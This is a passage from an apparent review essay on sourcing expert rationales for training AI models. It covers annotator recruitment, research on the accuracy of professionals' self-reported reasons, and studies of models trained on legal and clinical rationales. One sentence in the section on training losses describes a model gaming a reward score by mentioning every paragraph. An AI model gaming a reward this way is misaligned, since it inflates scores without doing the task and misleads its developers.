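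These results suggest that a dataset maker who wants a typical specialist's judgement will get closer to it by recruiting residents than students. They don't settle who should write rationales, because the exams collected ratings rather than reasons.

### Whom AI companies and researchers hire

AI companies now buy expert reasoning on a large scale. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the suppliers that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says the company's network has more than five million "experts", but he does not break that number down by qualification or experience.

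Much of the work is writing rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring a model's answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this to designing a bar exam. It also describes strict non-disclosure agreements and AI-powered video interviews to screen recruits. The agreements make it hard for outsiders to learn who wrote a given criterion.

Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of these workers for The Verge, according to Longreads. One of them had worked as a freelance journalist and in content marketing. She appears as Katya in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the feature. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her which company's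 model she was training or what the project was for.

Three Chinese doctors described similar jobs in 第一财经's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026). One, who had a three-year medical college education and had not yet taken the licensing exam, spent three years tagging diagnoses and treatments in hospital records. By the end, he did not earn his full bonus even when he tagged 300 patients' records a day. At that pace, a twelve-hour day allows 2.4 minutes per patient, but he said the longest records could take 20 minutes.

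Another, a recent neurosurgery graduate, scored conversations between users and an AI health assistant. She thought a new medical graduate could have passed the interview with a little preparation. Two people scored each conversation, argued until they agreed, and passed the result to a team leader. This is closer supervision than many academic datasets have, but the team leader returned work with too many perfect scores, so the scorers looked for faults even in very good answers. Some of the criticisms they recorded were therefore responses to the team leader rather than medical judgements. These individual accounts can't show how common such practices are.

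Academic teams usually report more about their annotators, though they use the word "expert" loosely. The six "legal experts" in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on compliance with the EU's AI Act, were law graduates, law students or qualified lawyers. Three of them reviewed each item, with moderate agreement. The medical "experts" for one part of *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) were three clinical doctoral students with at least a year of clinical experience. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), two law students annotated 42 tax cases after six hours of training, and a law professor made the final decisions. The students overlapped on only ten cases, so the professor had just one student's annotations for each of the other 32.

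### The case for trainees, and the case against

Trainees are much cheaper than senior experts. The two fifth-year medical students who judged summaries of clinical trials for *FactPICO* (2024) earned €12 an hour, and the doctoral students in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* received about $14 each for roughly an hour's work. Senior clinicians are also hard to recruit. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* needed only five clinicians to annotate 300 notes, but reports that recruiting them was "very challenging" because of their workload.

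The savings can pay for several annotators per item. If three trainees each label an item correctly 75 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is correct about 84 per cent of the time, rising to about 90 per cent with five trainees. In the chest X-ray study, a vote among all six annotators produced 122 labels that did not match the reference, compared with at least 201 for any individual. A vote without the best annotator produced 162 mismatches, still fewer than any individual, although it missed some findings that the student had labelled correctly.

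Adding annotators does not always make up for missing knowledge. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* compared ways to expand a project that had one medical annotator. Adding three people without medical training improved one model's score by 5.8 per cent, while adding a second medical annotator improved it by 9.2 per cent. Trainees know more than laypeople, so the gap between trainees and experts would probably be smaller.

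Majority voting also fails when annotators share a blind spot, as three students from the same course might. It doesn't work for free-text rationales either. Someone has to choose one or combine them, and that person needs the expertise the project was trying to avoid paying for.

The strongest argument for having trainees write rationales is that they spell out their steps. A student's long explanation may be more useful than an internist's ten propositions for teaching a model how a conclusion could follow from the evidence, if someone checks the explanation for errors like the cat bite. But it is weaker evidence of how experienced people decide, because a student who has never had to discharge a patient or advise a client may give the textbook reason and leave out the practical one.

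Training annotators and checking their work uses up part of the savings. *MAUD* took more than 10,000 hours of work by students, lawyers and researchers, and its annotators were volunteers. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), upper-year students at a highly selective law school needed weeks before they could consistently tell which style of statutory interpretation a US Supreme Court passage used.

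Review by one senior person also changes whose judgement the data contain. If a professor overrules two students, the reference rationale is hers, even if the paper lists several annotators. The reviewer is sometimes a trainee. In *Language Models for Multilabel Document Classification of Surgical Concepts*, medical students and a surgical resident annotated notes on abdominal operations, and the resident "served as the ground truth".

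## Can decision-makers report their own reasons?

Rationales can come from the people who made the decisions instead of outside annotators. Decision-makers know what information they had and what they were trying to achieve, but they may well be wrong about how much each consideration influenced them. People seem to report their thinking more accurately while they are deciding than when explaining it afterwards.

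### Explaining oneself as an observer would

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people asked for their reasons report what would plausibly cause such a decision, based on theories they share with others, rather than a memory of how they decided. For example, a man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

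On this view, people are often right about their reasons because common theories are often right, so an observer who holds the same theories should be right just as often. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

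Each participant rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each detail had affected each rating. A detail's actual effect was the difference between the average ratings with and without it. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
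|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, and observers were equally accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, but fewer suspect that they rate someone more favourably when they expect to meet her.

If this applies to professionals, a judge who explains her own ruling may be using the same legal theory as the outside lawyer. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that either had found what caused the decision.

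#### How strong is the evidence?

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their own reasons. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered. But some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, and position may have been only one of several causes.

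Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "process" that people supposedly can't observe. In their 1977 article, Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they paid attention to, felt and intended, and called this knowledge of content. Without a clear boundary between content and process, it is easy to reclassify any accurate report as knowledge of content or as a theory that happened to be right. Critics also reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistics and concluded that participants did have some access to their own reasons.

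The averages in that experiment could hide such access. If the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to one participant and irritated another, and both reported this correctly, their average report would be "no effect". An observer might guess the same, even though each participant knew something about herself that the observer did not. Each correlation also rests on only five details, and with so few points a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The low figures in the table therefore can't establish that participants had no insight.

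The experiment therefore supports caution about self-reports more than it supports the claim that they are worthless. Its most useful idea is to compare self-reports with observers' guesses, because a decision-maker's account shows special knowledge only if it is more accurate than a well-informed outsider's guess.

### Choice blindness

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. According to UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook, participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps immediately and mentioned about 10 per cent more afterwards. In most of the other cases they justified a choice they had not made. Some cited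 features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been reasons for their original choice.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) then compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices. Word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning showed very few differences. A reader would have had little chance of telling which explanations were invented.

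A true account and a false one can use the same words, so the explanations for real choices were not necessarily invented too. Participants also noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look at the faces. The Lund group later repeated the trick with shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps. That extends the result to real products, but it is not an independent replication.

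Neither experiment tested professionals at work. A judge who had spent a month on a case would surely notice if someone reversed the result. She might be less likely to notice a small change in the reasons, such as a registrar's draft that replaces her ground for the decision with a neater one that leads to the same result.

### Inferring an expert's reasons from her decisions

Researchers use judgment analysis to check an expert's stated reasons against her behaviour. They give her many cases in which the facts vary, record her decisions, and use regression to estimate how much weight each fact had. They then ask her what weights she thinks she used.

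Suppose a magistrate reads about eight defendants and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely she would be to keep each in custody before trial. The cases cover every combination of three yes-or-no facts.

| Serious charge | Missed court before | Weak local ties | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10 |
| No | No | Yes | 14 |
| No | Yes | No | 32 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Yes | No | No | 62 |
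| Yes | No | Yes | 58 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 |

Because the facts are perfectly balanced, each weight is the difference between two averages. Her ratings average 69 for the four serious charges and 21 for the other four, so the weight of a serious charge is 48. The same calculation gives 18 for missed court dates and 0 for weak ties. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the regression is:

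rating = 12 + 48 × (serious charge) + 18 × (missed court) + 0 × (weak ties)

This formula predicts every rating to within two points. The magistrate then divides 100 points among the three facts by how much she thinks each mattered, and gives them 40, 30 and 30. The fitted weights, on the same scale, are 73, 27 and 0, so she has overstated the importance of local ties and understated that of the charge.

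But the zero is an average. Weak ties raised her rating by four points in two comparisons and lowered it by four in the other two. She may have had a subtle reason for this, or she may just have been inconsistent. A regression that only adds up separate effects can't tell which.

Real case files cause another problem, because facts tend to occur together. If serious charges and weak ties always appeared together, no regression could separate their effects. Researchers therefore usually invent cases in which the facts vary independently, although some of the combinations are unrealistic.

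Nisbett and Wilson knew of such studies, mostly with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The experts' stated weights differed seriously from the fitted ones, but nearly every study found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson called this almost the only evidence, outside research on learning, that people can report what influences them at all. They attributed the correspondence to training, because a clinician learns which test scores ought to matter and can repeat the rule. To test whether experts know more than the rule, they suggested asking experts for their weights before showing them any cases, or asking what weights a typical colleague would use.

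### What family doctors thought they were weighing

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues used judgment analysis to study how doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. They recruited 35 general practitioners in and around Plymouth, about a quarter of those they contacted. Each doctor read descriptions of about 130 imaginary patients on a computer and rated how likely they would be to prescribe. Each description gave 13 facts, including cholesterol level, smoking and the patient's attitude to treatment. Afterwards, the doctors scored each fact from 0 to 10 for its influence on their decisions.

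The table gives six of the 13 facts. The second column counts doctors for whom the fact had a statistically significant weight in either direction, and the third counts doctors who reported that it influenced them.

| Fact about the patient | Significant weight (of 33 doctors) | Reported influence (of 34 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 31 |
| Attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 |
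| Smoking | 14 | 30 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 6 | 28 |

Across all 13 facts, the average doctor reported using about ten and had significant weights for about four. Some of this gap is statistical, because with 130 cases a small but real weight can easily fall short of significance. But the doctors did not describe these influences as small. They gave family history a median score of 7 out of 10, and its average fitted weight was 0.06, compared with a score of 9 and a weight of 0.38 for cholesterol.

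The errors were mostly claims to have used facts that the doctors had actually ignored. When doctors reported ignoring a fact, they usually had. For anyone collecting rationales, this suggests that a clinician's list of what she disregarded may be more reliable than her list of what she relied on.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew the risk factors were medically relevant but found it too hard to combine so many of them. If so, the doctors' stated reasons described what a good decision would take into account.

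Many doctors openly described how a patient's smoking affected their prescribing, but they disagreed with each other. Nineteen said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and 11 said they were more likely. Some thought treatment was a waste of money while the patient still smoked, and others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient changed. According to the fitted weights, 11 doctors were significantly less likely to treat smokers and three were significantly more likely.

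#### Is the problem just one of description?

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, tested whether the mismatch arose because doctors knew how they decided but couldn't express it as scores, and rejected this explanation. She also rejected the possibility that the mismatch was an artefact of fitting a linear model. Her doctors' stated policies resembled the information they had chosen to look at more than the information they had used.

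*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports similar results from two further studies. In the first, 32 family doctors tried to recognise their own policies in sets that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had derived from their prescribing. In the second, 30 doctors chose which information to see, and their choices matched the weights they reported but not the weights fitted to their decisions.

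So the doctors may have reported honestly and fairly accurately what they had looked at. A doctor may read a patient's family history carefully every time and still prescribe according to cholesterol alone. Her account may work well for a rationale dataset meant to record what an expert considered, but it is much weaker evidence of how much each consideration influenced her decision.

### Magistrates and the nine facts

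In England and Wales, most magistrates are lay volunteers. When a criminal case is adjourned, they decide whether the defendant waits in custody or goes free, with or without conditions. By law, they must consider factors including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and community ties, and the strength of the evidence.

*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) describes a study, done for a doctoral thesis, that asked 81 magistrates to decide 41 hypothetical cases. According to *Conditional Bail Decision Making in the Magistrates' Court* (Dhami, 2004), the magistrates came from 44 randomly selected courts, but each chose whether to return the booklet of cases. Every case gave nine facts, which included legal factors, the defendant's gender, race and age, the prosecution's request and the police's earlier bail decision. After deciding the cases, the magistrates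 ranked the nine facts by importance.

Dhami used 27 cases to fit three rules to each magistrate's decisions and seven new cases to test them. The other seven were repeats, to check consistency. For the analysis, she combined conditional bail and custody into a single "punitive" category. The rules work as follows:

- The weighted sum adds up all nine facts according to their importance and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold.
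- The simple count does the same but treats every fact as equally important.
- The Matching Heuristic checks the most important fact first. If it has a particular value, such as a serious charge, the rule predicts a punitive decision and stops. Otherwise it checks the next fact or, if there are no more to check, predicts unconditional bail.

| Rule | Correct on the 27 fitted cases | Correct on the seven new cases |
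|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Weighted sum | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Simple count | 69.4% | 63.0% |

For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version of the Matching Heuristic checked only one fact. Yet the magistrates reported that all nine facts mattered to their decisions. Their rankings of the facts barely correlated with the rankings inferred from their behaviour (average Kendall's tau-b of 0.09). Of the 61 magistrates whose decisions fitted a single fact, only 13 had ranked that fact first. The magistrates tended to rank the legal factors higher than their decisions implied, and gender and the police's decision lower.

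#### Did they really use one fact?

The evidence that magistrates relied on a single fact is weaker than the evidence that they misjudged their own priorities. On the fitted cases, the Matching Heuristic barely beat the weighted sum. On the new cases, its advantage of about six percentage points amounts to less than half a case per magistrate. The spread of decisions on the fitted cases suggests that always guessing a magistrate's more frequent decision would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best rule improved on that by only about nine points. No rule could have been perfect, because the magistrates did not always make the same decision when a case was repeated (average kappa 0.69).

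Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied the model-fitting procedure from a published version of this work to simulated data and showed that the work's conclusions were not valid. A rule can predict a decision without describing how the person made it, and a short rule may predict well even when the person considered more information than the rule uses.

The average correlation of 0.09 should also be interpreted with care. Suppose a magistrate used only the charge and knew it. Her decisions would contain no information about the order of the other eight facts, so their inferred order would be noise. Only eight of the 36 pairs involve the charge, so the expected correlation would be about 8/36, or 0.22, despite her perfect insight. The 13 magistrates out of 61 are better evidence. Random ranking would have produced about seven, so the magistrates had some insight, but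 not much.

Some magistrates may also have known their reasons but preferred not to state them. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of one bench wrote to her, "it worries me that you are bringing race into it." Dhami distinguishes what magistrates say publicly about their decisions from what they privately believe, and her ranking task measured only what they say publicly. A magistrate who knew that she was harder on men would have had good reason to rank gender last.

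Dhami and Belton (2017), in *On getting inside the judge's mind*, acknowledge that such research is often dismissed because the participants were not judges deciding real cases. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* partly answers this objection with bail decisions from two courts. A simple heuristic again predicted the decisions better than a more complex model. The decisions followed what the police, the prosecution or an earlier bench had decided, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. Deferring to a prosecutor could be sensible if the prosecutor knows more about the defendant, but a magistrate who did so and then cited community ties would be supplying her own reason for a decision someone else had made.

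Often there are no stated reasons to check. JUSTICE's *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023) criticises the significant lack of published data on remand decisions. Mountford Chambers' *A Comedy of Errors* (2024) cites a November 2023 report which found that in more than 60 per cent of bail decisions, magistrates' courts did not refer to the legal test. Lay magistrates omitted it more often than professional judges did.

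### Thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon accepted that people often invent their explanations, but argued that researchers had been asking at the wrong time and in the wrong way. In their account, people can report the thoughts that currently occupy their attention, and saying these thoughts aloud while working slows the task but otherwise changes it little. If someone later asks a person why she made a decision, she may no longer remember her thoughts and have to infer an answer.

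Suppose a woman multiplies 24 by 36 in her head and says, "Six times 24 is 144, thirty times is 720, so 864." An observer learns which steps she took and could locate a mistake. If she gave only the answer and a researcher asked a week later how she had reached it, she might instead describe the method she learned at school.

Thinking aloud is informative only if the person speaks during the task, or immediately after a short one, and her thoughts are already in words or easy to put into words. The researcher should also ask her to say what she is thinking, not to justify it, and should interrupt only to remind her to keep talking if she falls silent. The method also misses steps that practice has made automatic, so a dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance may have nothing to report except its name.

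A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best, covering 94 studies and almost 3,500 participants, provides good evidence that simply thinking aloud has little effect on accuracy. Participants who had to describe or explain their thinking tended to do better than those who worked silently, which suggests that the request changed how they worked. An annotator who must justify each label as she goes may therefore choose different labels from one who doesn't.

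This evidence shows that speaking does little harm, but a report can still be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon supported the validity of these reports by comparing what people said with other traces of their thinking, such as where they looked and how long each step took. These checks work best on puzzles and arithmetic, where researchers can list the possible ways to reach an answer, which they can't do for a diagnosis or a legal ruling.

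In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) tried the method on much the same decision that Evans and colleagues had studied. Twenty general practitioners thought aloud about six patients while the researchers revealed information step by step. The researchers coded each remark by the information it referred to and whether it favoured prescribing. Some doctors again took smoking as a reason to prescribe, and others took it as a reason not to. The doctors appeared to be searching for arguments for or against the drug, which regression weights would not have revealed.

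The two sides of this debate are closer than they first appear. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can describe the intermediate results of their thinking, but warned that accuracy falls with time. They also noted that their experiments did not test people who were coached or who were interrupted by a researcher mid-judgement. Ericsson and Simon did not claim that people could observe everything that influenced them. A shopper thinking aloud while choosing stockings would probably have mentioned the knit but not the position.

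The main obstacle for dataset makers is practical. Judges deliberate in private, and a physician can hardly voice every suspicion in front of a patient. Thinking aloud is mostly limited to simulated cases or old records, where the expert isn't treating the patient and her answer doesn't affect the outcome.

### What the decision-maker's own account adds

The decision-maker still has information that no outsider can get from the file. In the invented detention case, the presiding judge could say that she never read paragraph 15 before she voted, or that the man's weight loss troubled her. The outside lawyer marked paragraph 15 and left out the weight loss, and the lawyer could not have discovered either mistake from the facts. The judge is less reliable on whether the weight loss changed her vote, since she can't know how she would have voted without it.

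A decision-maker's account can have authority even if it is inaccurate. The reasons a court publishes are the ones the parties can challenge and later courts will read. Even if a judge privately relied on something else, the published reasons remain the court's official grounds. An outside lawyer may write a better argument for the same result, but that argument does not have the same authority.

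The decision-maker also has to answer for her reasons, which an annotator rarely has to do. If she rules that identical wording made the extensions unlawful, the next applicant with identical extensions can hold her to that reason. But as with clinical notes, responsibility encourages people to give reasons they can defend, which may not be the reasons they acted on. The magistrates ranked the legal factors near the top, as one would expect from people who know which reasons they are supposed to have.

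A dataset maker who can reach the decision-maker should therefore ask her early, mainly about what she saw, what she set aside and what she was trying to achieve. Her estimate of how much each fact mattered is also worth recording, but as a claim to test against her decisions in other cases.

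## What does a model learn from someone else's reasons?

A model trained on someone else's reasons learns to produce reasons that resemble them. It sometimes makes better decisions too, but the training doesn't guarantee that it bases them on the reasons it gives. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes developers' hope that a medical model that learns why an answer is right will generalise better and be easier for people to interpret and audit.

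### Three ways to train on a rationale

Developers can penalise a model for selecting passages that differ from those a person chose, fine-tune it to write the person's explanation, or reward it for explanations that match a reference. Each method has its own loss, a number that training minimises. The invented detention case can illustrate all three. Its facts section has 25 paragraphs, of which the court cites 12 and 19.

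When the aim is to select the court's passages, let z_i be 1 if the model selects paragraph i and 0 if it doesn't, and let s_i record the court's selection in the same way. With N paragraphs:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (1/N) Σ |z_i − s_i|

The prediction loss measures how far the predicted outcome is from the right one, and λ sets how much the rationale counts. A model that selects paragraphs 12 and 15 differs from the court on two paragraphs (15 and 19), so the penalty is λ × 2/25. A model that selects nothing also differs on two paragraphs and receives the same penalty, so only the prediction loss discourages an empty selection.

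Fine-tuning a model to write an explanation raises the probability it gives to each word r_t of the reference, given the case x and the words so far:

loss = −Σ log p(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_t−1)

Suppose the reference begins "the local court never gave fresh reasons". If the model divides its probability equally between "never" and "always", that word adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. Dividing it equally between "gave" and "provided" also adds 0.69, even though only "always" would reverse the meaning.

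With a reward, the model writes its own explanation e, and a scoring function m compares it with the reference r:

loss = −(average of m(e, r) over the explanations the model might write)

The score could measure shared words or come from another language model. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists both options, among others. The model being trained doesn't have to copy the reference's wording, but it will exploit any weakness in the score. If m is the share of the court's reasons that an explanation mentions, a model can get the maximum score by mentioning all 25 paragraphs.

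### Training on the paragraphs a court cited

Chalkidis and colleagues tried the passage-selection penalty on Strasbourg cases, with silver rationales as the reference. Their model gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, keeps the ones scoring above 0.5, and uses them to predict which rights the applicant invoked.

They compared it with models that saw no rationales in training. One had only a sparsity requirement, which adds |0.3 − share of paragraphs selected| to the loss to push the model to select about 30 per cent of the paragraphs. Another also had to select paragraphs that worked better than a random selection. The table shows the models' R-precision against the outside lawyer's marks and their results on two deletion tests of faithfulness, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

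| Training | R-precision, lawyer's marks | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity alone | 0.519 | 0.063 | 0.181 |
| Court-cited paragraphs | 0.514 | 0.053 | 0.191 |
| Sparsity, and must beat a random selection | 0.536 | 0.040 | 0.204 |

Training on the court's citations did not make the model's rationales match the lawyer's any better. More surprisingly, it did not make them match the court's better either, since the supervised model only tied with the model trained with sparsity alone on the court-cited paragraphs. Scores varied enough between training runs that they could have hidden a small benefit or harm.

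A mismatch between the two parts of the loss may explain the result. The model was predicting the applicant's complaint, but the citations come from the court's ruling, so the penalty can push the model to select a paragraph that doesn't help it predict the complaint.

The faithfulness scores were slightly better with supervision than with sparsity alone, but best for the model that had to beat a random selection and was trained without human rationales. These scores need some caution because the model mixes information between paragraphs before it selects any, so a selected paragraph can contain information from one that was not selected.

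All the models also relied on surface features. They treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for a complaint of torture, and mentions of appeals to higher courts as support for a complaint about liberty, even when the text contained no concrete evidence for the complaint.

### Asking an expert what to ignore

T.Y.S.S and colleagues used expert advice in the opposite way, asking a specialist in Strasbourg law which signals a model should not use. To find candidates, they trained small decision trees, which predict an outcome from the presence of a few words. They then removed the most predictive words and trained new trees to find the next most predictive ones. The expert sorted the words into legally relevant and spurious, which took far less time than marking passages in hundreds of cases.

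One spurious word was "represented", which comes from a stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer that opens nearly all the cases the court had rejected on formal grounds. When the researchers inserted the word into the facts of a case with a violation, trained models changed their prediction. This shows that relying on legally meaningless signals does harm, at least in models of this kind, which build on a legal version of BERT.

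To remove such signals, the researchers divided their model into a part F that turns the text into numbers and a part C that predicts the outcome y from those numbers. They added extra classifiers, D_k, which try to recover each misleading attribute d_k from the same numbers. The attributes were the country, the length of the text and the presence of spurious words. F and C are trained on:

loss = L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ λ_k L(D_k(F(x)), d_k)

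L is the error of a prediction. Because of the minus sign, F does better when the extra classifiers fail. Training therefore favours numbers that help predict the outcome but not, say, the country.

The table compares this model with one that had no such treatment. The researchers had already removed the paragraph numbers in both cases. The scores are R-precision against the paragraphs that experts marked.

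| Task | Untreated | Misleading signals removed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (older dataset) | 0.315 | 0.345 | 0.013 |
| Which rights the applicant invoked | 0.415 | 0.448 | 0.031 |
| Which rights the state violated | 0.419 | 0.460 | 0.008 |
| Which of the invoked rights the state violated | 0.419 | 0.449 | 0.071 |

The gains are small but consistent. Predictive accuracy fell by about a point or less on the first three tasks and improved on the fourth. The expert also rated highlighted words in 40 cases and preferred the treated model, but the same expert had chosen what to remove.

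This method changes what the model's predictions can depend on, unlike training it to write better explanations. Even so, more than half of the model's top paragraphs are ones the lawyer did not mark. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that their models came to rely on other spurious signals that the decision trees had not found.

### Learning to write like a judgment

*Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents PredEx, a dataset of 15,222 cases with explanations from India's Supreme Court and High Courts. Ten law students, mostly in their third and fourth years, annotated the judgments over 19 months, each handling about 30 a week. They had to extract the passages pivotal to the judge's reasoning and add no legal reasoning of their own. One student read each judgment, and senior experts settled doubtful points. The rationales are therefore the parts of the court's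 stated reasons that a student selected as pivotal.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, on about 12,000 of these cases. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, first trained the same model on the plain text of about 138,000 Indian judgments. The ratings in the table come from experts who reviewed explanations for 50 cases. A rating of 3 means the explanation is partly accurate but missing critical details, and a 4 means it is comparable to the reference.

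| Model | ROUGE-L | Expert rating (1 to 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.21 | 3.06 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on PredEx | 0.44 | 2.84 | 52% |
| Trained on plain judgments | 0.23 | 3.26 | 51% |
| Plain judgments, then PredEx | 0.44 | 3.54 | 76% |

Fine-tuning on the students' extracts doubled the overlap with the reference, but the expert rating fell by 0.22. On 50 cases, that drop could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the explanations did not improve. The appellant won exactly half of the test cases, so the fine-tuned model's predictions were hardly better than a coin toss, even though it explained them in the language of a judgment. Nigam and colleagues describe this model as performing notably well, but their own ratings do not support that.

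This study shows the harm directly, since training raised the similarity score without improving the explanation or the decision. The cause is less certain. The model could raise its score by learning to copy, because the references are sentences from the judgment and the model receives the last 1,000 words of the document. The researchers also limited its answers to 512 tokens, which cut some short.

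Experts rated the explanations from the model with both kinds of training 0.7 points higher than those from the model fine-tuned on PredEx alone, although the two models had the same ROUGE-L score.

Explanations may also have helped this model predict. A version with both kinds of training that only predicted the outcome was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the version that also explained its prediction. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* attributes the difference to deeper reasoning. That is possible, but the gap is surprisingly large for one change in the task, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

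### Clinicians' reasons from published case reports

Medicine has better evidence that a model can learn from human reasons. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects diagnostic reasoning from published case reports, in which clinicians explain afterwards how they diagnosed an unusual patient.

The researchers began with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the clinicians had discussed alternative diagnoses. OpenAI's o4-mini divided each report into three parts: the facts a reader needs to make the diagnosis, a numbered list of the clinicians' reasons with quotations, and the final diagnosis. It also scored the reports for quality, and the researchers dropped those that described the patient poorly, did not state a diagnosis, or discussed fewer than two plausible alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the remaining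 cases with the original articles, and the researchers removed any case in which it flagged a problem. This left 14,489 cases, of which 13,092 were for training and 897 for testing.

Four physicians then reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. They found no invented details in 98 per cent. In 92 per cent, the diagnosis matched the article and a reader could reasonably infer it from the facts. In 93 per cent, the reasoning was faithful to the report and clinically relevant.

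To measure how much of the clinicians' reasoning a model reproduces, Wu and colleagues used reasoning recall. If R is the set of reasons in the report and T the set in the model's reasoning, then for each case:

recall = |R ∩ T| / |R|

A model that mentions two of the clinicians' three reasons for a case scores 0.67 on it, whatever else it writes. The reported score is the average over all cases. Another language model checks whether each reason is present. A physician reviewed 89 of these results and agreed with 84.

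Before fine-tuning, each model rewrote the numbered reasons as continuous text itself, so that a stronger model could not add its own knowledge. The table shows results on the test cases before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct at first attempt | Correct at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 → 0.485 | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.324 → 0.486 | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% |
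| MedReason 8B | 0.407 → 0.522 | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% |

On average, recall rose by 29 per cent and accuracy over ten attempts by 41 per cent. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) These small models had clearly learned something about diagnosis, since their accuracy over ten attempts also rose on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that were not in the training data. Llama's, for example, rose from 21 to 31 per cent.

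The main results include no model trained on the same 13,000 cases with the diagnoses alone, so it is harder to say whether the models learned this from the reasons. Some or all of the gain could come from training on more rare diseases. MedReason offers a partial comparison, because it is a version of Llama that other researchers had already trained on reasoning written by language models. Before any training on clinicians' reasons, it was right at the first attempt on 16.9 per cent of the journal's cases. Llama rose from 7.0 per cent to the same score after training on clinicians' reasons. The two training sets contain different cases, but the result gives no sign that training on clinicians' reasons improved diagnosis more than training on synthetic ones.

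The recall figures also have two weaknesses. Where possible, the researchers measured recall on an attempt that reached the right diagnosis, so a model may score higher just because it is right more often. Recall also doesn't penalize extra reasons, and models that wrote longer reasoning had higher recall (a correlation of 0.79).

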